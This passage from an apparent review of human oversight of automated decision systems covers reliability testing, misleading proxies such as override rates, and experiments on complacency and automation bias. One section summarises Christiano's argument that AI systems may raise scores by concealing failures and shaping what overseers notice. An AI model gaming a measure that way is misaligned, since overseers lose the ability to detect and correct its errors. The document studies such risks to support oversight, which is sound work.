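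Both papers discuss software that controls aircraft and reactors, and their conclusion does not apply to every system. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The claims office can also accept a much higher failure rate than one in a billion. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 cases without an error. It decides that many cases in 30 working days, but the hard part is finding out whether the decisions were right.

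*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance is longer when a test must do more than show that the rate is below a limit, and much shorter for more common events.

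| What the test must show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent better than human drivers' (80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

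Establishing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock also note that safer cars are harder to assess, because failures become too rare to count. When failures are rare, overseers also get little practice in handling them.

### Bigger fleets, near misses and prior evidence

One reply is that a hundred cars is a strangely small fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, a contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good way to learn the death rate eventually, but Kalra and Paddock were asking how to learn it before consumers use the cars, and running a fleet that large means testing the cars on the public.

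*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry analyses for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula for driving without a death. The multi-billion-mile figures do use the normal distribution, but they assume dozens of deaths, enough for it to be a fair approximation.

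Counting near misses and minor failures is more promising because they accumulate much faster, as the table shows. But we can infer deaths from crashes only if the machine's crashes are about as deadly as people's. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers do, but whose crashes are three times as likely to kill, would cause 50 percent more deaths, and a crash count would make it look twice as safe.

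Developers also count disengagements, which occur when a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues found that models of falling disengagement rates are useful for planning tests, but they argue against basing safety decisions on the trend. Complacency is one reason for caution, because takeovers also fall when drivers watch the road less.

Evidence from before the test can also reduce the test mileage needed. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor states one belief she can defend, such as being 90 percent sure that the car meets its design goal. Many complete sets of prior beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

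Suppose the design goal is one death per 10 billion miles, and the assessor wants to be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If there are no deaths in testing, the calculation compares just two possibilities, that the car barely meets its goal or that it is slightly worse than a human driver. If she starts 90 percent sure that the car meets the goal, she needs about 69 million test miles under their formula. She needs 273 million if she starts 50 percent sure, which is about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if she starts only 10 percent sure.

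The saving is real, but it depends on the 90 percent figure, which someone has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could be a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a developer's good reputation is a sound basis for confidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still allow a one in 12 chance that the next one will be unsuccessful. An assessor has even less basis for confidence in an opaque AI agent that has no simple safety subsystem.

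Measuring reliability is still useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people cited them for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they had never proposed. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Some complex systems are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, though nobody could have demonstrated that reliability in advance.

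### Accuracy and the errors it averages away

Most organisations judge an AI system by its average accuracy, which gives every error the same weight. Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 claims concern urgent medical treatment. The system wrongly decides 20 of the 9,900 ordinary claims and 40 of the 100 urgent ones, so its accuracy is 99.4 percent. An update then corrects ten of the ordinary errors but adds five urgent ones. Accuracy rises to 99.45 percent, even though the share of urgent claims the system decides wrongly has risen from 40 to 45 percent.

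Accuracy also covers only what the test scores. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* measured how much a model can leave out when its task is narrow. Its 64 written radiology cases each contained a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time when told to report everything significant. When they were told instead to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. The two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up but left out the dangerous finding in 69 to 75 percent of cases. A test that scored only the nodule work-up would have counted those cases as successes.

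Newer or larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under the narrow instruction, although only nine of its answers could be compared, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in most cases even when told not to. The cases were artificial, AI models did the scoring, and developers have since released stronger systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to hospital practice today. When a model omits a finding, a doctor who sees only its report has no sign of it, and a doctor who also has the scan can find it only by reading the scan.

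In the same study, a second model reviewed the first one's reports with an open instruction and recovered all 24 omitted findings. This worked because the omissions came from the first model's narrow instruction, which the reviewer did not share. The reviewer also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases with nothing to find.

Accuracy on a single try can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each variant, which takes 16 correct answers. The same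 five models averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 percent on a single try and 63 percent on the stricter measure.

Scores inevitably fall when one error in 16 counts as failure. The questions are also unrepresentative, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also didn't give people the equivalent test. Individual volunteers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, and if their errors were independent, they would get four in a row right only about 68 percent of the time. The results therefore don't show that people are more consistent than the models.

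The pattern of errors matters more to an overseer than the size of the fall. A model that failed one variant usually got the other three right, so testing one version of a task reveals little about how the model will do on similar versions. Repeating questions did not expose the errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, either. It was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and had a 97.9 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries, so when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong again. An overseer who reruns a question and gets the same answer therefore learns very little about whether that answer is correct.

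Asking a different model helps less than one would hope, because different models can fail on the same problem. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle, while the other three variants caused little trouble. Butler and Finelli described an older version of this problem, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a vote among the versions' outputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Multiplying the versions' individual failure rates together, as engineers are tempted to do, would therefore underestimate how often they fail at the same time.

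According to an AI judge, the models expressed doubt or offered alternatives only about 19 percent of the time when they failed a question, ranging from 39 percent for Anthropic's models to 7 percent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so an overseer may not learn much from an expression of doubt.

### Override rates

Organisations that cannot measure accuracy directly often count how many of the system's decisions their staff overturn. Suppose that in January the claims system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the overseer catches 80 percent of the errors. She overturns 40 decisions, or 4 percent. By December she overturns eight, or 0.8 percent.

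The system may have improved. If it now makes ten errors and she still catches 80 percent, she overturns eight and two wrong decisions go out. But if it still makes 50 errors and she now catches only 16 percent, she also overturns eight, and 42 wrong decisions go out. The override rate is the same in both cases because it is the product of the error rate and the chance of catching an error, *p* × *d*, and neither can be calculated from the product alone.

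High approval rates, including those that developers record for coding agents, are ambiguous in the same way. To separate the two explanations, someone must measure *p* or *d* independently, for instance by having a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the first result. The calculation above also assumes that she never overturns a correct decision. If she sometimes does, the override rate could stay steady while she misses more errors, because she could also be overturning more correct decisions.

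### Outcomes that nobody records

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. The claims office can investigate the claims it pays, but it learns nothing more about a claim it refuses unless the customer appeals.

Suppose the system refuses 100 claims, of which 30 are valid. Six of those 30 customers appeal and win, so the records contain six wrong refusals when there were 30. Customers who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights are probably less likely to appeal, so the unrecorded errors may also affect different people from the recorded ones. More data of the same kind will not correct the figure, because it will still omit wrong refusals that were not overturned on appeal.

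Retraining can also perpetuate the gap. If the supplier retrains the system on recorded outcomes and counts every unchallenged refusal as correct, the new version learns to refuse the same kinds of claim. The office could check refusals by having a clerk decide a random sample of them afresh. A bank could similarly test its rejections by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans.

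### When a measure comes apart from its goal

The measures discussed so far are misleading even when nobody tries to improve them, and trying to improve them creates a further problem. If the office rewards its supplier for reducing complaints, the supplier can do so by making the decisions fairer, or more cheaply by writing refusal letters that sound final and give the appeals address only on the last page.

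AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalized this point in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error against a score, so it advances measurable goals faster than ones that are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

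At first, pursuing the measure serves the goal reasonably well, and people correct the measure when they notice a gap. As the systems become more capable, Christiano expects them to find more ways of raising the score that do not serve the goal, including ways that affect what people notice. Police forces might lower complaints by concealing their failures and giving citizens a false sense of security. The figures would keep improving, and there might never be a moment at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. In the terms used here, the detection lag would have no end. (The essay's other half, about AI systems that seek influence, is a separate argument.)

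One objection is that institutions already work this way. Companies and schools have pursued imperfect targets for generations, while rivals, courts and journalists exposed the worst results. Christiano accepts that such corrections will work for a while, so the disagreement is about whether they can keep pace. That depends on whether someone keeps learning about the real outcome from a source the system does not influence. The claims office has such a source as long as customers can appeal to an outside body and know how.

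AI may also make difficult goals easier to measure. A model that can read a whole claim file can judge whether the decision was fair, which a count of complaints cannot do. This weakens Christiano's premise that measurement will lag behind, but somebody must still check whether the model's judgements of fairness are right. If its developers train it on what reviewers approve of, approval replaces the complaint count as the proxy for fairness.

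The essay reports no measurements, and its prediction is hard to refute because a harm that nobody notices looks the same as no harm. Dekker and Hollnagel made a similar criticism about complacency. A fair test would use a goal whose true outcome becomes known late but reliably. A researcher could train successive versions of a claims system to reduce complaints, have independent assessors reassess a random sample of its refusals, and check whether the gap between complaints and wrong refusals widens with each version.

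## Laboratory experiments: people monitoring reliable automation

An experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there were to catch, unlike a manager who has only an override rate. Most such experiments have found that people overlook failures they could easily have seen, at least when they have other work to do. The results are less consistent on whether more reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures.

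### A flight simulation with three tasks

Many of these experiments use a desktop flight simulation in which participants do three tasks at once. They use a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on a target in the centre of the screen. They keep the fuel in two draining main tanks at the right level by pumping more in from four supply tanks. They also watch four engine gauges for a reading that leaves its normal range, which happens occasionally and has to be reset.

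The experimenter then automates the gauge monitoring. In some versions, the automation finds and fixes malfunctions itself. In others, it shows a red alert, and the participant finds the faulty gauge and presses a key. The automation's reliability is the share of malfunctions it catches. When it fails to catch one, the reading stays out of range and no alert appears. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), the participant has ten seconds to notice before the gauge resets itself and the program records a miss.

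The faulty reading stays on the screen for all of those ten seconds, so a miss nearly always means that she did not look at the gauge or looked without taking it in.

### Steady and changing automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do all three tasks in four 30-minute sessions. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, and for the others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency caused by automation harms performance.

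Some of the participants with constant reliability had automation that was consistently poor. Onnasch and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of people being insensitive to how reliable their automation is. Participants may therefore have relaxed more because the automation was steady than because it was good. Perhaps changes in reliability reminded people that the automation needed watching.

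The effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which watching the gauges was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The failures were evidently easy to see, so poor visibility cannot explain why people missed them in the first experiment. Reliable automation alone also does not seem to make people stop watching within a session. It seems to do so only when they have another task, as Parasuraman and Manzey's later model of complacency assumes.

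Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to give less of it to the task a machine is already doing. This defence is weaker for people whose automation was always poor, because they had as much reason to watch the gauges as people in the low phase of the changing condition.

### A single failure

Failures in these simulations are far more common than in most workplaces. Onnasch and colleagues programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten minutes, so even their best alarm, which missed one malfunction in 16, failed six times an hour. Real operators may seldom see a failure, so these results might not apply to them.

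Molloy and Parasuraman answered this criticism in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) with an experiment in which the automation failed only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The failure came either in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session or in the last ten.

More people caught an early failure than a late one, both in the group with all three tasks and on the simple vigilance task. People who only watched the engine display did equally well early and late. Because performance also fell on the simple task, the vigilance decrement may account for some of the decline in the three-task group.

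People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. But malfunctions are usually much more frequent under manual control, because the person has to deal with all of them. Part of the difference could come from the failure being rare, which could make it harder to notice even without automation.

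### Nearly perfect automation

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring was "severely impaired" at levels of reliability they considered realistic, and it got worse as people gained experience with the system. Performance depended heavily on the type of display, and people did worst when the monitoring was mentally demanding.

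As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and detected fewer failures. In a dissertation on the same questions, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors. Trust may have made them careless, but this correlation doesn't establish that.

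But overlooking failures can also increase trust, because a system seems perfect to someone who has noticed none of its errors. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Sibley, Devlin and colleagues asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the errors and rose among those who did not.

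The experimenters also tracked participants' eye movements. Participants who detected the errors looked at the centre feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often. This finding does not explain why some participants looked more than others.

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) tested whether expectations affect detection by varying participants' expectations while keeping the failure the same. In their air traffic control simulation, automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but failed to do so once. Instructions led some participants to expect low reliability at the time of the failure and others to expect high reliability. Those who expected low reliability were better at detecting the failure, although the automation had worked equally well for both groups until then.

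Bowden and colleagues also found that automation lowered participants' workload, but participants did no better at the tasks they still had to do by hand and reported feeling more disengaged. At least some of the attention that automation freed seems to have gone to nothing useful, which is evidence that people who monitor less are not always using their attention efficiently.

### Why reliability sometimes makes no difference

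In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. They detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability, but did worse under a high workload.

This result differs from Bailey and Scerbo's partly because each participant watched all the displays together. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust such a system as a whole instead of judging each display separately. If so, the experiment shows that people do not readily tell good automation from bad when the two are side by side, but it does not establish that someone supervising a single 95 percent reliable system would watch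 it as closely as someone supervising a single 70 percent reliable one.

Onnasch and colleagues gave 52 engineering students alarms of four different reliabilities, with 13 students in each group, and had another 13 students work without an alarm. Students with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, and this changed little over three ten-minute blocks. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more and more, much like the students with no alarm. The table gives the share of the alarm's failures that each group caught. Its last column combines that share with the alarm's reliability, assuming that the students responded correctly to every alert.

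| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Alarm failures the students caught | Malfunctions missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 69 percent | 75 percent | 79 |
| 75 percent | 71 percent | 74 |
| 88 percent | 58 percent | 53 |
| 94 percent | 51 percent | 30 |

Detection fell steadily as reliability rose, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that reliability has no effect, because a reliable alarm rarely fails and so provides little data on detection. The 13 students with the most reliable alarm faced three failures each and caught 20 of the 39. A larger study might well have found a significant decline.

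The last column shows that although the students with the best alarm caught the smallest share of its failures, they and the alarm together would have missed the fewest malfunctions. Better automation can therefore make people worse at catching its failures and still reduce total misses. In the actual experiment, this advantage shrank with practice, and by the last block the groups with alarms no longer differed significantly in the share of malfunctions that person and alarm caught together.

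The range of reliability also matters. The best display in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment was wrong one time in 20, so participants had reminders that it could fail. Bailey and Scerbo were interested in much more reliable systems, and a single failure over three sessions gives people hardly any reminders. Detection of failures could stay fairly flat as reliability rises from 70 to 95 percent and then fall at higher levels. A good test would use one simulation and assign separate groups to reliabilities from 70 to well above 99 percent, with enough people in the highest-reliability group to make up for the shortage of failures.

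The type of failure may matter more than how reliable the automation is. Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and Sibley and colleagues found a similar gap. A false alarm draws attention, but when automation misses something, people have to notice that it did nothing. Wrong refusals at the claims office are hard to notice for the same reason.

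### Noticing that an aid has got worse

In all these experiments, participants had to catch individual failures. An overseer may also need to notice that a system has become less reliable overall, for instance after a supplier's update.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed data from an earlier experiment of theirs. Sixty people used an automated aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. They first learned how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 percent, in a training phase that usually lasted 60 trials. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or, without warning, was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants verified each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable. Each person completed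 12 such scenarios, which also varied in whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms.

Tan and colleagues fitted curves to the reports and calculated the size of decline that a participant had a 50 percent chance of having reported by a given trial. After 20 trials, this was 18 percentage points for an aid that started at 75 percent and 16 points for one that started at 90 percent. Both figures are extrapolations, since no aid declined by more than ten points. The figures were about six and seven points, respectively, after 60 trials, and 2.5 and 4.6 points after 100. Results for the two starting levels did not differ reliably until 80 trials.

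A higher starting reliability therefore seems to make people slower to notice a decline, although the lower threshold for the less reliable aid comes partly from false reports. According to the fitted curves, after 100 trials a typical participant had a 31 percent chance of reporting a decline in a 75 percent reliable aid that had not changed, compared with 9 percent for an unchanged 90 percent reliable aid. A real decline of five percentage points raised these chances to 68 and 55 percent, respectively.

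Participants were thus more willing to report a decline in the poorer aid, but somewhat better at telling a real decline from none when the aid had started out good. Declines in the better aid may have been easier to detect because a fall from 90 to 85 percent increases the number of errors by half, from 10 to 15 in 100 trials, while a fall from 75 to 70 percent increases it by only a fifth. The experiment suggests that a good record makes people more cautious about reporting a decline, but not that it makes them unable to see one.

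These participants had been asked to look for a decline, and they verified every output. They also had plenty of errors to learn from, unlike the overseer in the claims office. If the office's error rate doubled from two to four in 1,000 and she read 100 files, there would be a 67 percent chance that none contained an error. She could therefore miss the increase even if she was able to recognise every mistake and showed no complacency or automation bias.

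### Checking without seeing

People can also open the right information and still approve a wrong answer. Reichenbach and colleagues found several cases of this in their experiment with 88 students, described earlier. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence, but it adds a second experiment that used the same simulated life-support system.

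In the added experiment, 14 engineering students diagnosed faults without help, and 42 used one of three automated aids. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the necessary repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got the 19th wrong. The experimenters had given the students with aids the same warning to check the diagnoses.

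Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Six students followed the simplest aid, seven the second and five the most automated, which was not a significant difference. Whether the aid gave a diagnosis at all seems to have mattered more than how much of the task it took over.

The aids were still useful overall. Students with an aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults, compared with 91 percent for students without one. Over all 19 faults, that works out to about 0.4 wrong diagnoses per student with an aid and 1.7 without. But if the 19th fault had been the only dangerous one, the students would have been safer without an aid.

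Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The computer's log shows that students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent the same time on them as when the aid was right, which suggests they had not noticed the contradiction.

The experiment with 88 students was designed to test this explanation. The experimenters stopped the simulation straight after each student's decision and asked what the readings had shown. From the answers, they learned that some students had opened the readings without taking them in. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

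Across both experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened everything they needed to check it. If a company audited its overseers by recording which files they opened, those 16 would pass. Bainbridge's objection to relying on operators' logs also applies to such an audit.

The evidence is mixed on whether automation bias grows with experience of an aid. In the added experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were helpful but not essential. They continued to open about 94 percent of the essential ones, so they may simply have been getting more efficient. They skipped more of the necessary steps when checking was laborious, completing 98 percent when two readings were enough but 91 percent when they also had to intervene in the system to see how it responded. Students with the most highly automated aid skipped the most steps in these difficult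 checks.

The experiment with 88 students found no significant growth in bias over a longer run of correct diagnoses. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring declined with experience, which is better evidence that the problem grows, perhaps because their participants returned for several sessions.

The rate at which people follow a wrong diagnosis also varies widely between similar experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier ones in which it was 21 and 75 percent. Neither figure is a safe estimate of the rate for a different aid in a real control room.

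### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the first experiments on the effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that miss rates can reach 40 percent or more when untrained people search for targets that appear in at most 10 percent of images.

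Search of this kind differs from the radar watch that Mackworth studied. A radar blip soon disappears, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the person decides to move on. People who miss a rare target could therefore have looked for longer.

The effect extends beyond students looking at artificial images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. Targets can also be much rarer at work than in the laboratory. For example, breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

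One possible explanation for the misses is that searchers require stronger evidence before they report a target they think is unlikely to be there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as this kind of shift in the searcher's criterion. A person who sees a faint shadow and decides it is probably nothing has dismissed the signal. Another possible explanation is that searchers stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's mind wandering as they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of the misses. In that case the searcher does not read the signal, even though the image is in front of them.

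Someone who approves an AI agent's work is in a similar position to these searchers. Each output stays on the screen until she decides, and errors in the claims office are rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. But unlike a baggage screener, who knows what a gun looks like, she may not know what kind of mistake she is looking for.

The low-prevalence effect also makes the automation experiments harder to interpret. More reliable automation fails less often, so people may detect a smaller share of its failures because they trust it or simply because failures are rare. Bowden and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every participant the same single failure and varying only what they expected. Their result suggests that expectations matter even when the number of failures is the same.

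### Short sessions, students and low stakes

A laboratory session lasts from half an hour to a few hours, while an overseer may work with the same system for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory the effects of experience usually develop over months and years, and suspect that their experiments underestimated how much manual skill people lose. Long experience could also help, since an overseer may learn which kinds of cases the system gets wrong, something students have little chance to learn in two days on a simulator.

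Many participants are students, who may be less skilled than professionals but also less set in their routines. Manzey and colleagues argue that their engineering students resemble the people who operate such systems. Pooled experiments could test whether professionals do any better than students.

The laboratory conditions could bias the results in either direction. Manzey and colleagues paid each student 70 euros for completing the study, and a failure of the simulated life-support system could not hurt anyone. People might check more carefully if a mistake could kill someone. On the other hand, the students had recent training, explicit warnings to check the aid and an experimenter recording every click, and few employees have all three in their daily work.

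The most serious limitation of these experiments for understanding slow failures is that none let an error spread for months or allowed people to discover it later through a complaint. If a participant misses a fault on an engine gauge, the gauge resets after ten seconds, the program records a miss, and nothing gets worse. The experiments therefore measure whether people catch a failure promptly, not how long they would eventually take to notice it.

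Realistic error rates would also take a long time to reproduce. At one error in 500 decisions, a participant would have to review about 5,000 files to encounter ten errors, which at two minutes a file is roughly four weeks of full-time work. Experimenters therefore make failures more common than they are in the workplace, or plant a single failure and learn only whether each person caught it. With a single failure, even a fairly large study is imprecise. In the study by Sibley and colleagues, 34 percent of participants identified the miss, but the figure could easily be 23 or 45 percent in a similar group.

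Experimenters also choose failures that participants can detect, since otherwise they would have nothing to measure. A high miss rate in the laboratory therefore shows that people overlooked available evidence. Someone would have to examine the claims office's files to find out how many of its wrong refusals leave any evidence there.

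## Pooled experiments and the dispute over professionals

Most of the experiments described so far varied the automation's reliability. Others varied how much of the task it takes over, but most of these are too small to settle much on their own. Pooling them allows a test of the *lumberjack effect*, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, explains the name with the saying "The higher the tree, the harder it falls."

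The pooled experiments support the claim, though they provide less evidence about failures than about routine work. Nearly all the participants were students, and two researchers who looked for the same trade-off in nuclear power plant crews did not find it.

### Four stages of automation

Researchers compare automated systems by dividing a task into four stages. On a drive home, a navigation app gathers traffic reports (information acquisition), calculates that an accident ahead will add 20 minutes to the trip (information analysis) and picks another road (action selection). A self-driving car also steers (action implementation). Automation can also do more or less within a stage. For example, the app might list three routes, recommend one, or switch to a new one unless the driver objects.

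A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or also takes over later stages. This definition ranks systems but does not measure how far apart they are. It also cannot rank a system that does much of the analysis against one that does a little of the choosing.

For a designer, how failure performance declines as automation increases matters as much as whether it declines. If failure performance held steady until automation was nearly complete, the designer could automate up to that point without worsening it. If it falls with each increase in automation, the designer has to weigh each improvement in routine performance against worse performance during rare failures.

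### What 18 experiments found together

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and once by how well people did. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

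They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is +1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The version that allows for ties gives 0.82 if only the most automated of three conditions does significantly better than the others. The team averaged the taus across experiments.

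| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance on returning to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 worse, 4 no difference, 2 better |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.242 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |

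The result for routine performance is strong, but the result for failures is much less secure because it comes from nine experiments. The average tau for failures was −0.337. If there were no ties, this would mean that people did worse in the more automated condition in about two pairs out of three. The team used a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and got a *p*-value of 0.031. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Without the experiment that showed the steepest decline, the average tau would be about −0.25 and would not be significant on either test.

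Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which automation delayed people's responses by half a second could have the same tau as one in which the delay was half an hour. A designer therefore cannot use the pooled figures to estimate how much a given amount of automation will worsen people's performance when the automation fails.

"Failure" also has a narrow meaning here. The nine experiments measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. That is a visible failure, whereas the overseer in the claims office has to notice wrong refusals while the system appears to be working. The situation awareness figure is closer to her problem, because the team counted people as having lost awareness when they followed wrong advice or missed something the automation had failed to flag. But this makes it hard to use lost awareness to explain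 missed failures, since the measure already includes some of them.

### From analysing information to choosing actions

The team next looked for conditions that made the trade-off steeper, and singled out six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual control. The team concluded that the critical boundary lies between analysing information and choosing actions, and suggested that people who choose the actions themselves maintain a better understanding of the situation.

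This led them to reject the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. Every increase seemed to bring some benefit and some risk. If people may have to take over, they recommended leaving those people at least part of the work of choosing and carrying out actions.

The boundary is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure the return to manual control. Onnasch and Manzey, two of the meta-analysis's authors, had worked on both. In one, the experiment with the simulated life-support system, 42 students each used one of three aids. Students generally did worse by hand after using a more automated aid, but about as many followed the wrong diagnosis with each aid. Crossing the boundary may therefore harm people's ability to take over more than their ability to notice an error.

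The team also found the boundary after the fact. They had looked at participants' expertise, the number of tasks and display design, and none made a clear difference. With so few experiments, they could easily have missed a real difference, and they could have mistaken a chance difference for an important one.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it, which risks turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. If they are right, an organisation could move from decision support to automation without deciding to. A claims office, for example, might buy software to summarise files and find that its clerks simply accept the recommendation at the end of each summary.

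### Few professionals in the pool

Four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined these four separately and found little sign of the predicted pattern. More automation improved routine performance in an experiment with airline pilots but worsened it in one with military personnel working outside their speciality. The other two experiments found no difference. The four taus for routine performance average almost exactly zero.

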